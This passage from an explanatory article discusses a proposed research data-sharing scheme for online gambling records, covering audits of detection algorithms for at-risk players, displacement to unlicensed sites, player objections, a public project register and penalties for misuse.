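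Bedford also worries that faith in algorithms crowds out other solutions. But supporting better data doesn't rule those out. Newall, for example, wants both universal tracking and slower games for everyone. A benchmark could help Bedford's case, because if it showed that detection systems miss most people in trouble, that would be a good argument for rules that don't depend on detection.

### Would players move to unlicensed sites?

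Operators often warn that regulation drives customers to illegal competitors. Nikkinen doubts that the black market is as significant as the industry suggests, or that regulators are powerless against it. In the 2022 Swedish survey, barred customers often found somewhere else to play, but sharing customers' records with a research body doesn't stop them from betting as before.

Norway is a better test of strict rules, since it requires registration and limits losses. The study of Norwegian account records suggests that restrictions there have helped keep losses from being concentrated among a few players. But the records cover only legal games, so the study can't rule out that losses look less concentrated because heavy gamblers moved to foreign sites.

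None of this measures how customers react to having their records shared for research. Those who never read the privacy notice would presumably not react, but a few who did read it might leave, particularly if newspapers described the scheme as government monitoring of gamblers. A regulator could measure the effect by having half the operators tell their customers about the sharing in January and the other half in July, then comparing how many customers each group lost in between. Bank records from volunteers who left could show whether they had stopped gambling or moved to an unlicensed site.

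### What the first release has to get right

Ghaharian and colleagues think the first release must avoid a privacy failure to win the trust of operators and the public. The first version should therefore be small, perhaps a few thousand survey respondents from several online casinos, with all analysis done inside a secure system.

The research body should publish a register of every project it approves or refuses. Each entry would list the researchers, their funders, the research question, the data fields used and the reporting deadline. If a vendor tested its software and the software did badly, the register would still show that the test took place. Operators could have a few weeks to correct errors in their data before results appeared, but no power to delay publication.

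Players also need a way to object, even where the law does not give them one. The personal link in each survey invitation could lead to the research body's website, where players could remove their records with one click, without the operator being told. Objections can distort the audit's results. Suppose an algorithm finds 800 of 1,000 at-risk players, a sensitivity of 80%. If 200 of the 1,000 object, and the algorithm had missed half of them, its measured sensitivity rises to 87.5% (700 of the remaining 800). The research body should publish the number of objections from each operator's customers, and investigate if one operator has far more than the others.

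Penalties should apply to everyone who could misuse the records. A researcher who tried to identify a player would lose access and face a fine, and so would their institution if it had been careless. Operators would face penalties for using survey answers in marketing. The act should also forbid officials from using the dataset to investigate individual players, because a promise from the current regulator would not bind the next one.
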